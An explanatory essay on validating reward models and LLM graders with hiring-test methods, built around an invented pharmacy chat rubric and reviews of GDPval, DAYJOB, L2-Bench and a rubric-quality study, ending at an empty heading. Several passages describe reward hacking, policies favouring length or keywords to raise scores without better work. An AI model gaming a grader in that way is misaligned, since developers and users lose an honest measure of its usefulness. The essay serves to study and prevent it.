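# Using job-analysis validation methods to check what reward models and graders actually score

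## How graders are built and how hiring tests are validated

Companies that build AI systems such as chatbots and coding assistants use automatic graders to score what those systems write. Some graders are reward models, which are trained to take a question and a response and return a number, higher for a better response. Others are LLM graders, which are large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) that follow written instructions to score or compare responses. Developers train new systems on these scores and also use them to pick which response a user sees, so a feature that raises the score tends to become more common in what the system writes. Some of these features, such as length, formatting and a confident tone, have little to do with quality. An incidental feature is one that changes the score even though the task does not call for it.

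Personnel psychologists, who study work and hiring, have long faced a similar problem. An employer wants people who will do a job well, but at the moment of hiring sees only how they do on a test. The profession's answer is validation. Psychologists study the job, check that the test covers what the job requires, and check that people with high scores go on to work well. Developers could put a grader through the same steps. Researchers have tried several of the steps separately, but no published study appears to have taken one reward model through all of them. (The use of AI to screen job applicants is a different matter with its own literature.)

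### From preferences to a score

Most reward models are trained on comparisons. A rater reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one, usually without giving a reason. Developers collect many thousands of these choices, then train a model to score the chosen response higher than the rejected one. The model is typically a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number.

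The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the model gives response A the score a and response B the score b, then

P(rater picks A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0. For a difference of 1, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73, so the model predicts that a rater will pick A 73% of the time. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice, which is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. Training adjusts the scores toward the rater's choice in both cases, but the push is about 2.7 times as strong if the rater picked B, the response the model had scored lower.

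The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both changes no prediction. A score of 2.0 therefore means nothing by itself. Comparing it with the score of another response to the same prompt shows which response ranks higher, but not whether either is good.

Nothing in this procedure tells the model why A won, so it can learn to reward length. Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of responses to factual questions and always pick the one with more complete facts, without considering length. More complete responses tend to be longer, so the longer response wins 65 times. A model whose only input was length would fit these data best by scoring the longer response 0.62 higher, because the formula converts a gap of 0.62 into a 65% chance of winning. A real reward model also uses the text, but it detects completeness imperfectly, so length still helps predict which response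 won and training leaves some weight on it. If two responses then contain the same facts but one is padded, the model scores the padded one higher, even though no rater chose responses for their length. Training would correct this only if the data included enough pairs in which the padded response lost.

### LLM graders, and what developers do with the scores

An LLM grader needs no preference data of its own. The developer writes a prompt that contains the question, the response and often a rubric, a list of criteria that usually have weights. For a parent's question about a feverish child, a rubric might give 5 points for naming the symptoms that call for emergency care, 3 for the correct dose by weight and 2 for language a worried parent can follow. The grader decides which criteria the response meets and adds up the points. A response that names the symptoms in plain language but gets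 the dose wrong scores 7 out of 10.

People can read a rubric and dispute its criteria, which they can't do with the parameters of a reward model. A rubric total also has a fixed minimum and maximum, so a developer can at least state what a passing score would require. Incidental features still affect the score. A long response has more chances to meet a criterion by accident, and the language model interprets a criterion such as "thorough" based on its own training, which may well have included preference data like the invented set above.

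Developers use either kind of grader in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the model in training (the policy) writes responses, the grader scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. This loop runs many times. In best-of-n, the policy doesn't change. It writes n responses to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Both methods can amplify a mild bias. If sixteen responses are equally correct and complete, the length-sensitive reward model described above has little besides length to separate them. Best-of-16 will then return the longest nearly every time, even though the raters chose the longer response only 65% of the time.

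### What it means to validate a hiring test

In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court considered an employer that required either a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded black applicants. The Court found that neither was significantly related to success in the jobs, as the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel recounts in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The test may have measured intelligence well, but the company lacked evidence connecting it to the work.

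Psychologists judge validity for a particular use of test scores, not for the test itself. The same typing test can be valid for hiring transcribers and worthless for hiring their managers. The federal *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which set out how US employers should justify their tests, call for employers to validate a test for each purpose it serves. Under the guidelines, even for one job, evidence good enough to support a pass/fail cutoff may be too weak to support ranking the people who pass. As a legal rule, this applies only where ranking excludes more members of some group than a cutoff would, but the reasoning is general. A test can screen out every candidate who cannot read a wiring diagram and still fail to tell a good electrician from an excellent one.

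That distinction matters for graders because reinforcement learning and best-of-n use reward models to rank responses, often when all of them are decent. A reward model that reliably marks down gibberish and off-topic answers is useful as a filter, but this is weak evidence that it can rank decent responses well. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, apply similar reasoning to the AI tools that recruiters use. They match each kind of evaluation to the strongest claim it can support, and note that an AI agent's success at recruiting tasks does not establish that it selects the right people.

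The Guidelines accept three kinds of evidence, and a test for technical-support staff can illustrate them.

The first kind of evidence comes from the test's content. If candidates answer real customer problems that resemble what support staff deal with in a normal month, the test is a sample of the job. The employer has to show that the sample represents important parts of the work, which requires first studying the job systematically (job analysis). The case is stronger when the test is closer to the real task and setting. A multiple-choice quiz on networking terms would have a weaker claim than the customer problems and would need other evidence to support it.

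The Guidelines also describe criterion-related validity, in which the employer compares test scores with an independent measure of performance, called the outcome criterion. This could be the share of problems that each new employee solves at first contact. The usual legal threshold is a relationship that would arise by chance no more than one time in twenty. Large samples make this threshold easy to meet. With 10,000 cases, a correlation of 0.02 is enough, although it accounts for only 0.04% of the variation in performance. The Guidelines set no minimum correlation, but they say a test is more likely to be fit for use when the relationship is stronger and covers more of the important parts of the job. Data sets for graders often contain many thousands of comparisons, so a finding that scores are "significantly related" to usefulness would mean little without the size of the relationship.

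An employer relies on theory when a test is meant to measure an underlying quality, or construct, such as patience or judgment. The employer must show that the test measures the construct and that the construct matters for job performance. A questionnaire might measure patience accurately and still be useless if patient employees solve no more problems than impatient ones. The Guidelines describe construct validation as "an extensive and arduous effort" that takes a series of studies, normally including studies of outcomes.

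They also do not allow content evidence alone to support a test that claims to measure a trait such as intelligence, common sense, judgment or leadership, because such a claim rests on inferences about mental processes that the test's questions don't directly reveal. Instructions to graders use many words for such traits. Under this rule, a developer could not defend a score for "helpfulness" or "good judgment" merely by showing that experts find the rubric sensible. Content evidence can provide much more of the support for a criterion such as "the code runs without errors on the customer's data", because running without errors is an observable property of the work.

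### Where the practice is written down

Psychologists rely on two professional documents besides the Guidelines. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by three American associations for education research, psychology and educational measurement, covers all kinds of testing. The *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures*, from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), applies the same ideas to hiring. The current editions date from 2014 and 2018. Both treat validity as one overall judgment about how well evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of the scores, with content, outcomes and the rest as sources of evidence. The Guidelines are older and refer to the 1974 edition of the Standards, which explains why they present the three kinds of evidence as separate routes that an employer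 can choose between. The later view seems better for graders, since a developer will rarely have enough evidence of any single kind.

Four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against job discrimination, jointly adopted the Guidelines in 1978. The Guidelines have a legal purpose. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, an employer can be liable for a test that disproportionately excludes one racial group or one sex, even unintentionally, unless the test is job-related. The agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a sign of disparate impact. Validation is the main way for an employer to show that the test is job-related.

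The federal government is moving to withdraw the Guidelines. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that they are unconstitutional, and in July the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal civil service hiring rules, removed references to them from its regulations. By October the EEOC had sent a proposed rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The agency's published agenda had projected final action for November, according to the law firm Ogletree, but there was no news of a final rule by early December.

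This dispute is about liability for disparate impact, not whether validation works as measurement. The Office of Legal Counsel calls the validation rules onerous, counting 34 essential items of documentation for an outcome study alone. It argues that the law should not place this burden on employers whose tests are plausibly related to the job, but it does not dispute that a validation study can show whether a test predicts performance. The federal personnel office dropped the Guidelines but kept its own requirement that hiring practices rest on sound job analysis. SIOP, which represents people who do validation work and so has a stake in the outcome, opposes the rescission. *The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2025), its policy brief, asks for a modern replacement if the government goes ahead. The Guidelines cover decisions about employing people, so a developer can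 use the same method to validate a grader without taking on the legal duty.

### How hiring maps onto grading

| Hiring | Grading AI responses |
|---|---|
| Applicant | Response |
| Test | Grader |
| Job | Intended task |
| Job performance | Real usefulness of the response |
| Hiring decision | Training update, or best-of-n choice |

Grading is easier than hiring in one respect, because a grader scores an actual piece of the work, such as the answer the parent will use when a child has a fever. Most hiring tests look at a small sample of behavior, and the employer has to guess from it how someone will work for years.

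The comparison is also weaker because a policy trains on the test. A human applicant may study for an exam but takes it only once or a few times, whereas a policy in reinforcement learning submits responses repeatedly, and each round of scores changes what it writes next. The Guidelines call for the people in a validation study to be representative of the candidates who normally apply, and they say that a study can go out of date as the job or the labor market changes. They set no interval for rechecking a study, and the evidence for a hiring test might hold up for years. With a grader, every update shifts the policy's responses toward whatever scores well, which can include ways of scoring well without doing the task better (reward hacking). A correlation between scores and usefulness that a developer measured before training may not hold afterward.

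A general assistant also has no single job. Hiring validation begins with a particular job or a group of jobs that share their main tasks. The Guidelines presume that the work in two jobs differs if neither the observable behavior nor the product is the same. Fixing a spreadsheet formula and drafting a condolence letter have neither in common, yet the same chatbot may do both and the same reward model may score both. Applied strictly, the presumption would require a developer to collect separate evidence for each family of tasks, and evidence from spreadsheets would not justify the scores on letters. The hiring method fits a grader for one narrow task, such as answering billing questions for a single company, far better than a grader for everything people ask of a chatbot.

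## Using job analysis to decide what a grader should score

A developer needs a list of the features a task requires before checking whether a grader rewards incidental ones. Personnel psychologists get such a list from a job analysis. They write down the tasks that make up the job, collect examples of people doing it notably well or badly, ask experienced people to rate the tasks, and work out what each task requires.

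The steps are easiest to follow with a narrow grader as the example. Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a chat service in which a language model answers patients' written questions about their medicines, and a grader scores the answers. No one appears to have published a job analysis for such a grader, so the tasks, incidents and ratings below are invented for illustration.

### From tasks to requirements

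An analyst starts by watching people do the job, interviewing them and reading their manuals, then writes a list of short task statements. A usable statement names a specific action, such as "Checks a new medicine against the patient's other medicines to find harmful combinations." "Gives good advice" is too vague, because two people could read the same conversation and disagree about whether it happened.

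For the chat service, the analyst would interview pharmacists and also read a random sample of patients' messages. Interviews alone would give a slightly wrong picture because the assistant's job differs from the pharmacist's. A pharmacist often has the patient's record open, while the assistant may have only a message such as "can I take this with my blood pressure pill?" The assistant then has to find out which pill the patient means, a task that a pharmacist might not think to list.

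Task statements describe ordinary work but reveal little about what separates good work from bad. Flanagan (1954), in *The critical incident technique*, set out a method for finding this out, which grew from wartime research on selecting US Army aircrews. The analyst asks people who know the job to recall specific events in which someone's action led to success or failure. They describe the situation, what the person did and what happened next. Pharmacists might report incidents like these:

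- A patient with arthritis asked about a missed methotrexate tablet and got the usual advice for a daily medicine. Methotrexate for arthritis is a weekly medicine. The patient began taking it every day and ended up in the hospital.
- A patient asked whether two cold remedies were safe together. The pharmacist asked for both labels, saw that each contained acetaminophen, and told the patient to take only one.
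- A patient wrote that a new tablet had made their lips swell. The reply began with four paragraphs on common side effects and put the advice to call an ambulance at the end. The patient stopped reading before reaching it.

The swollen-lips incident shows a fault in the order of the answer, which would probably not have appeared in a task list. But people tend to remember dramatic events, so a collection of incidents is a poor guide to how often things happen. To estimate frequency, the analyst sends the task list to subject-matter experts, people who know the job well enough to rate it, who here would be pharmacists who answer such questions. They rate each task for importance and frequency, and sometimes also for difficulty and the consequences of an error.

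| Task | Importance (1–5) | Frequency (1–7) | What a good answer shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find out exactly which medicine the patient takes | 5 | 7 | Names the medicine, or asks |
| Check it against the patient's other medicines | 5 | 6 | States any harmful combination and what to do |
| Explain what to do after a missed dose | 4 | 6 | Gives the rule for that medicine |
| Explain how to store a medicine | 3 | 6 | Gives the storage instruction |
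| Tell the patient how well the evidence supports the answer | 4 | 4 | States doubt where the evidence is thin |
| Recognize symptoms that need emergency care | 5 | 2 | Puts the emergency advice first |

The last column differs from hiring practice. In hiring, analysts infer the knowledge, skills and abilities that a worker needs for each task, because the employer is choosing a person. A grader has only the answer to score, so each requirement must describe something visible in the text. For example, a pharmacist must know that methotrexate is a weekly medicine, so the requirement is that the answer says to take it weekly. A grader that cannot tell a weekly medicine from a daily one cannot score this requirement, however carefully the rubric is worded.

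The analyst then checks that every important task has at least one requirement and that every requirement traces back to a task or an incident. If a draft rubric includes "sounds professional" but no pharmacist can name a task that depends on it, the developer should drop that item.

### What the Guidelines ask of a job analysis

Section 14 of the Uniform Guidelines, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2003), allows any method of job analysis that produces the information a given kind of validation needs. For a claim based on a test's content, the analysis must identify the important work behaviors and their relative importance, and it must cover any product of the work. When a behavior is not directly observable, such as a pharmacist's reasoning, the analyst works from its observable parts and the finished work. This rule suits graders well because an answer to a patient is a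 finished piece of work.

An employer should measure behaviors that are critical, meaning that nobody can do the job without them, or important behaviors that together make up most of the job. In the table above, recognizing an emergency is rare but clearly critical. A grader that ignored it would not cover the job, even if it scored the everyday questions perfectly.

An employer who relies on content evidence to rank candidates should measure the aspects of performance that distinguish one level from another. Nearly every answer from a capable model will name the right medicine, so that requirement works as a minimum but will rarely decide which of sixteen answers is best. The analyst should also ask the pharmacists what distinguishes an excellent answer from an adequate one. Incidents of success, such as the one in which the pharmacist asked for both labels, can help them answer.

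### A specification for medication answers

The developer can then use the tasks, incidents and ratings to sort the features of an answer into those the job requires, those that are harmless but should not raise the score, and those that cause harm.

| Feature of the answer | Class | Source in the job analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the medicine, or asks which one it is | Required | Dosing rules differ between medicines |
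| States a known harmful combination plainly | Required if the patient takes both medicines | Checking for combinations |
| Puts emergency advice first | Required if the symptoms call for it | Swollen-lips incident |
| States that the evidence is thin or conflicting | Required if it is | Telling the patient how well the evidence supports the answer |
| Headings, bullet points, a greeting | Permitted, unscored | No task depends on them |
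| Extra detail that leaves the instruction easy to find | Permitted, unscored | No task depends on it |
| Applies the rule for a different medicine | Harmful | Methotrexate incident |
| Sounds certain when the evidence is not | Harmful | Telling the patient how well the evidence supports the answer |
| Hedges about an established danger | Harmful | Checking for combinations |
| Buries the instruction under other material | Harmful | Swollen-lips incident |

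"Long" and "confident" are not listed as features because neither always belongs in the same class. A patient who asks whether to take cetirizine, an allergy tablet, with food needs one sentence. A patient who has missed two contraceptive pills needs a longer answer, because the advice depends on the type of pill and where they are in the pack, and may include backup or emergency contraception. A grader that always rewarded or always penalized length would misjudge one of these answers.

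The right level of confidence varies in the same way. Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people who take the blood thinner warfarin. An answer should say so firmly, because a patient who reads that the combination "may not be ideal for everyone" could well take both. Few trials have tested the herbal supplement ashwagandha with antidepressants, so an equally firm answer about that pair would mislead. The job requires wording as firm as the evidence supports. In a different job, such as writing a sales pitch, a confident tone might itself be a requirement.

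The specification therefore replaces two features that are easy to measure with two that are harder. Software can count words, but a grader can judge whether an answer is too certain only if it has information about the state of the evidence. An LLM grader could get this from a pharmacist's reference answer. A reward model usually receives only the question and the response, so it relies on what it learned in training. A developer may find that the existing grader cannot score some of the specification's requirements.

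### How far AI benchmarks do this

AI researchers have begun to use job-analysis data, mostly to choose which tasks to test. The main source is O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in each occupation with survey ratings of their relevance, importance and frequency. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) used it to build *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work. They picked the highest-earning mainly digital occupations in every sector that contributes more than 5% of US economic output, which gave 44 occupations across nine sectors. To decide which occupations were mainly digital, they had a language model label every O\*NET task as digital or not. They weighted each task by the average of its three ratings, each divided by its maximum, and kept occupations in which digital tasks carried at least 60% of the weight.

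This is a reasonable way to choose occupations, but the same weights would make a bad rubric. In the medication example, suppose every pharmacist reports doing every task, so relevance is always at its maximum. Recognizing an emergency then gets a weight of (5/5 + 2/7 + 1)/3, or 0.76, while explaining storage gets (3/5 + 6/7 + 1)/3, or 0.82. A grader with those weights would give more points for a sentence about keeping tablets dry than for telling someone with swollen lips to call an ambulance. Frequency should influence how often a kind of question appears in the test set, but the importance of getting it right should determine the points.

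Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the 1,320 GDPval tasks from their own work and matched each one to the O\*NET list. Experts rated the tasks' representativeness at 4.4 out of 5 on average. They rated each task separately, though, and a set of realistic tasks can still leave out much of a job. The 220 tasks that OpenAI released cover 26 of O\*NET's 41 broad work activities but only 208 of its 1,470 specific tasks, or 14%.

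The link to job analysis does not extend to the grading. Experts in each occupation compared unlabeled pieces of work and chose the better one, and they could consider style, formatting and appearance as well as correctness. Patwardhan and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall and was especially strong on appearance, while GPT-5 was especially strong on accuracy. Whether Claude Opus 4.1 should rank first depends on how much appearance matters in each occupation. Text that runs off the edge of a slide is a real fault in a client presentation but may hardly matter in a working file. The experts' preferences alone cannot show whether they were responding to faults that matter in the job or ones that hardly do.

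The experts wrote down reasons for their choices, and those reasons resemble critical incidents. The models lost most often because they didn't fully follow the instructions. Other experts then rated how serious GPT-5's losses were and classed about 3% of them as catastrophic, a category that includes a wrong diagnosis. A win rate counts such a loss the same as a narrow one. A developer writing a specification for one of these occupations could start with these reasons and severity ratings.

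*DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a specification. Healthcare and finance professionals built its 130 tasks from work they knew firsthand, including medication reconciliation (checking a patient's different medicine lists against one another). Each task has its own rubric, typically with around 50 yes-or-no criteria. Many of these criteria describe the work in a way a job analyst would recognize. Some require an action not mentioned in the request, such as urgent transfer to a hospital that can treat strokes. Others forbid a particular plausible error, as the "harmful" rows do in the medication specification. All 50 healthcare rubrics contain at least one such prohibition.

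The paper describes three layers of review for correctness, completeness and solvability, but it does not describe deriving the criteria from a study of the job. The criteria rest on the professionals' experience instead. That may work well for a single task, but it leaves no record of why a criterion is there or how much it matters. The benchmark gives every criterion equal weight and passes an attempt only if it meets them all, which in effect treats each one as critical. In one finance task, the model has to find a $25.7 million pricing error and advise against sending a client's reports until someone corrects it. Finley and colleagues note that if the threshold were relaxed to 95%, an attempt could pass by finding the error even if it gave the wrong advice about when to release the reports. Importance ratings from a job analysis would have marked the advice as a criterion that every attempt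 must meet.

The benchmarks also differ in how much context their prompts give the model. GDPval requests average 337 words, while DAYJOB's healthcare requests average 49. GPT-5 did worse on GDPval when the researchers cut the context from the prompts. Patients write short messages and leave things out, so a test set of fully specified questions would omit the task of finding out which medicine the patient takes, which the pharmacists in the example rated highest on both scales.

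*L2-Bench* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for language teaching, comes closest to deriving criteria from a profession's work. It began with five established frameworks. Four describe what language teachers or writers of teaching materials should be able to do, and the fifth describes what learners can do at each level of proficiency. From these, the researchers drew 12 competencies with 31 subdivisions, and wrote criteria that apply to every task within a subdivision. They added criteria specific to each task and general ones, such as suitability for the learner's age, whose weight changes with the situation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, depending on its importance. A developer can therefore trace many of the criteria to a named part of the profession's work, and 221 practitioners later rated the tasks and criteria.

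Professional frameworks differ from a job analysis because they set out what a profession believes its members should be able to do, which may differ from what the work requires day to day, and they contain no incidents of success and failure. Edgell and colleagues also do not address whether the answers help anyone learn a language. DAYJOB and L2-Bench have detailed criteria, but these are not based on task ratings. GDPval has task ratings but no criteria derived from them, so a developer would have to combine the two approaches by deriving detailed criteria from task ratings.

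### When the grader has no single job

All of this assumes a single job to analyze, but a reward model for a general chatbot covers many. Personnel psychologists have a milder version of this problem in large organizations, where analyzing every job title separately would take too long. They group jobs that share their main tasks into families, and section 14 lets an employer combine such jobs in one outcome study to get a large enough sample. Questions about medicines and lab results could plausibly form a family, since both involve finding out the patient's situation, explaining a fact and noticing danger. According to *The Critical Incident Technique in Job Behavior Research*, critical incidents can also help extend task information to broad categories of jobs in similar settings.

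O\*NET's 41 work activities are even more general, because they apply across occupations. Pharmacists, lawyers and accountants all share "Interpreting the meaning of information for others", for example. But a requirement at that level amounts to little more than "explains clearly", which raters would interpret in different ways and which has nothing to do with weekly doses. Broad activities are useful for checking that a test set has no large gaps, but much less useful for deciding what earns points.

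The more practical answer is to write a separate specification for each use and limit each claim about the grader to the use specified. A developer could then report that a reward model ranks medication answers well, but that there is no evidence of how well it ranks condolence letters. The objection defeats the claim that one reward model measures quality in general, but few developers need that claim to decide whether to use a grader for a particular purpose.

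Separate specifications are easier to apply to an LLM grader than to a reward model. The developer can give an LLM grader the relevant specification with each question, and could share the general parts by using layers of criteria like those in L2-Bench. A reward model uses the same parameters to score every question. If it learned from essay requests to favor length, it may well favor longer answers to the question about cetirizine too. The specifications would help a developer find that error, but fixing it would take new training data or a separate model.

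Someone also has to decide which specification applies to each message. "My mother keeps forgetting her heart pills and I'm exhausted" is both a medication question and a request for support. A sympathetic sentence adds nothing to the score under the medication specification but might be required under one for emotional support. Personnel psychology offers little help here, because an employer knows which job a candidate has applied for.

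Many chatbot conversations, such as those about naming a dog or settling an argument about a film, don't correspond to any occupation, so O\*NET has no ratings for these tasks and there are no experienced workers to interview. A developer could ask users what makes a good answer, but if users are asked to choose between responses, their choices are just more preference data and will again reflect length and tone.

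## Checking a rubric's content against the job

A developer's final rubric can drift from the specification it was based on. Someone adds a line about tone, merges two criteria to save space, or copies the point values from another project. Personnel psychologists guard against this by showing a finished test to people who know the job and asking whether each item belongs. A developer can do the same with a rubric, then check whether anything is missing and whether the points are assigned to the right criteria.

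### Voting on each criterion

In 1975 C. H. Lawshe, an industrial psychologist, proposed a simple way to count the experts' answers. Each expert labels an item "essential", "useful, but not essential" or "not necessary". If n of N experts choose "essential", the content validity ratio (CVR) is

CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

The ratio is 1 when every expert calls the item essential, 0 when exactly half do and −1 when none do. Suppose ten pharmacists review three criteria from a draft of the medication rubric, for a question about two medicines that interact. (The votes are invented, like the rest of the example.)

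| Criterion | "Essential" votes | CVR |
|---|---|---|
| Names the interaction | 9 | (9 − 5)/5 = 0.8 |
| Explains at length | 4 | (4 − 5)/5 = −0.2 |
| Sounds authoritative | 1 | (1 − 5)/5 = −0.8 |

The four pharmacists who voted for length may have been thinking of questions that need a long answer, such as the one about missed contraceptive pills. So the developer should ask about one type of question at a time, or state in the criterion when a long answer is needed.

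A criterion that gets seven or eight votes is harder to judge. Lawshe's paper included a table of minimum ratios, which his colleague Lowell Schipper had calculated by comparing the votes with chance. If ten experts each voted by coin toss, nine or more would choose "essential" in 11 of 1,024 cases, or 1.1%. Eight or more would do so in 56 cases, or 5.5%, just above the usual 5% limit. A panel of ten therefore keeps a criterion only if it gets at least nine votes, a ratio of 0.80, so "names the interaction" barely passes.

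If five experts voted by coin flip, all five would rate an item "essential" 3.1% of the time, but four or more would do so 18.8% of the time. A panel of five must therefore be unanimous to keep an item, which makes small panels likely to discard good criteria. The last column below assumes that each expert votes independently and has a 90% chance of recognizing an essential criterion as essential.

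| Experts | Votes needed | Minimum CVR | Chance of keeping an essential criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 59% |
| 10 | 9 | 0.80 | 74% |
| 15 | 12 | 0.60 | 94% |
| 20 | 15 | 0.50 | 99% |

The minimum values in this table come from Ayre and Scally (2014), *Critical values for Lawshe's content validity ratio*. Wilson, Pan and Schumsky (2012), in *Recalculation of the Critical Values for Lawshe's Content Validity Ratio*, had suspected an error because Schipper's minimum rises from 0.75 for eight experts to 0.78 for nine, although it should fall as panels grow. Their recalculation lowered the requirement to four votes out of five and eight out of ten. Ayre and Scally showed that the rise is real, because votes come in whole numbers and the nearest passing votes are seven of eight and eight of nine. They also found that the recalculation used an approximation without its usual correction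 for whole-number counts. They advise against using the 2012 values, and their own exact figures require the same number of votes as the 1975 table for every panel size except 13.

In *Discovering the Critical Number of Respondents to Validate an Item*, Costa, Shimoda and colleagues (2024) object to treating a random vote as a coin toss. Experts choose among three labels, so a random vote would be "essential" one time in three, and seven "essential" votes out of ten would be enough to validate an item. By the same arithmetic, four out of five would also be enough, since random voting would produce at least four only 4.5% of the time, but their table still lists five as the minimum.

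Neither baseline deserves much weight, because pharmacists don't vote at random. Passing the test shows only that the experts lean the same way. A long rubric also makes it more likely that some criteria will pass by chance. If five panelists voted on 50 criteria by tossing coins, one or two criteria would win unanimous approval. A developer would do better to treat the minimum as a prompt for discussion. If one pharmacist in five rejects "puts emergency advice first", the others should find out why before anyone deletes it.

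Averages over a whole rubric need similar care. Polit and Beck (2006), in *The content validity index*, found that nurse researchers used two different methods to summarize such ratings, often without saying which. One method takes the share of items that every expert endorses, and the other averages the share of experts who endorse each item. If one of five experts dissents on four of ten criteria, the first method gives 60% and the second gives 92%.

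### Missing criteria and misplaced points

The ratio applies only to criteria in the rubric. If the draft has no criteria about emergencies, the pharmacists could approve every line and the grader would still ignore swollen lips. To find gaps, the developer can ask the experts to mark which criteria in the finished rubric cover which tasks, just as the job analyst matched tasks to requirements.

The points need a separate check. In the draft below, the pharmacists have voted on four criteria and the developer has distributed ten points.

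| Criterion | "Essential" votes | CVR | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says what to do about the interaction | 10 | 1.0 | 2 |
| Names the interaction | 9 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Explains at length | 4 | −0.2 | 4 |
| Sounds authoritative | 1 | −0.8 | 3 |

Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) propose three statistics for this comparison in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*. The first is the rank correlation between points and votes, which is 1 if they put the criteria in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. Here it is −0.6. The second is the share of points that go to core criteria, those that more than half the panel calls essential. Here it is 3 out of 10, or 30%. The third is the largest share of the score that a response can keep after failing one core criterion and meeting every other criterion. Here it is 90%, because an answer that never names the interaction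 can still score 9 out of 10. If the developer dropped the last two criteria and gave the others 6 and 4 points, the second statistic would rise to 100% and the third would fall to 60%.

The third statistic also rises with the length of the rubric. With 50 equally weighted core criteria, an attempt that fails one loses only 2% of the total score, even though the relative weights are correct. *DAYJOB* avoids this problem by requiring an attempt to meet every criterion. Aich and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics do not cover such all-or-nothing rules.

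They applied the statistics to 60 rubrics written by human experts, 30 from GDPval and 30 from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that AI agents perform by typing commands into a computer. But simulated experts voted on the criteria. For each task, GPT-5.5 wrote five one-line profiles of specialists, and a language model voted as each one. Based on these votes, core criteria held 83.5% of the points on average, but a response could fail one of them and keep 95% of its score.

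In 12 rubrics, every criterion received the same number of votes, so no ranking was possible. In the other 48, the correlation between points and votes averaged only 0.195, and ten rubrics had a negative correlation. Aich and colleagues describe these ten as weighting their criteria backwards.

The negative correlations could arise without a distinct group of badly made rubrics. The rubrics had about 15 criteria on average, judging by how many the researchers removed when they deleted half. With so few criteria, a rank correlation varies by roughly 0.27 through chance alone. If the points in all 48 rubrics had the same weak tendency to follow the votes, we would still expect about 11 correlations to fall below zero. The result is better evidence that experts generally assign points loosely, which is still worth fixing because a grader applies the points as written.

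### What happens when researchers damage a rubric on purpose

A useful check on rubrics should detect when someone makes a rubric worse in a known way. To test theirs, Aich and colleagues first needed a list of faults. Experts wrote 255 annotations on 85 rubrics from five sources, over four rounds. GPT-5.2 grouped the first criticisms into proposed categories, and the experts revised these until they found no new kinds of fault in new rubrics, ending with nine categories. In the table, the medication examples are invented, and the last column summarizes the experiment's results.

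| Fault | Example in the medication rubric | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | "Explains the risk appropriately" | Relevance fell slightly |
| Ungrounded verification | "The dose is correct", with no reference dose | Relevance fell slightly |
| Bundled criteria | "Names the interaction and says what to do", as one pass-or-fail item | Fewer criteria, and relevance rose |
| Missing criteria | Nothing about emergencies | Fewer criteria |
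| Rigid | "Presents the interaction in a two-column table" | Essential votes fell |
| Redundant | "Names the interaction" and "identifies the interaction" | More criteria, and more overlap |
| Hackable | "Uses the word 'interaction' at least three times" | Essential votes fell the most |
| Misaligned | "Recommends a cheaper brand" | Essential votes fell, and more criteria were irrelevant |
| Misplaced weights | 4 points for length, 1 for the interaction | Mainly the weight statistics |

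A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, made most of the alterations. For eight of the faults, the researchers altered half the criteria in each of the 60 rubrics, giving 480 damaged versions. They made 240 more by altering a quarter or three quarters of the criteria in 15 of the rubrics, for 720 in all. GPT-5.5 then scored every version on 17 measures, including the average content validity ratio, the number of criteria and their relevance to the task's objectives.

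Hackable criteria, which reward surface features such as keywords, headings and length, lost many votes. The trend across the three levels of damage implies that the average ratio falls by 1.55 when a rubric goes from no hackable criteria to all hackable ones. Each vote on a panel of five changes the ratio by 0.4, so on average almost four of the five simulated experts changed their vote on each damaged criterion. This suggests that panel votes should help keep incidental features, such as "at least 300 words", out of a rubric.

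The votes barely changed when Sonnet replaced concrete requirements with words such as "clear" or "high quality", so vague wording mostly went undetected. A panel would probably agree that an answer about medicines must be clear, so the criterion would pass, but two graders could apply it differently, and a fluent answer might satisfy both. Deleting criteria also left the ratio almost unchanged, because the remaining criteria were as essential as before.

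The researchers next trained a simple classifier to identify the fault from the changes in the 17 measures. It was correct for 75.0% of the 480 half-damaged versions, compared with 12.5% for guessing. It mostly confused similar faults. When the researchers counted the two kinds of ambiguity as one fault, and rigid and misaligned criteria as another, accuracy rose to 89.4%. Claude Opus 4.8, a frontier model, read the rubrics directly and identified the right fault 56.7% of the time.

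Aich and colleagues take this gap as evidence that the measures add information that a model's own judgment lacks. But the classifier had an advantage, because it received the difference between each damaged rubric and its clean original. Opus saw only one version, and its test also included the 60 undamaged rubrics, for which it answered "none" just 18% of the time. Some of the faults it reported in the others may have been real, since the original benchmark rubrics can have flaws too. A developer checking a new rubric also has no clean original for comparison, which makes even seven missing criteria hard to spot. Aich and colleagues concede that diagnosis outside the experiment would need norms from a large set of rubrics, which they don't supply. The experiment does establish that different faults change the measures in different ways.

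### How merging criteria raises a relevance score

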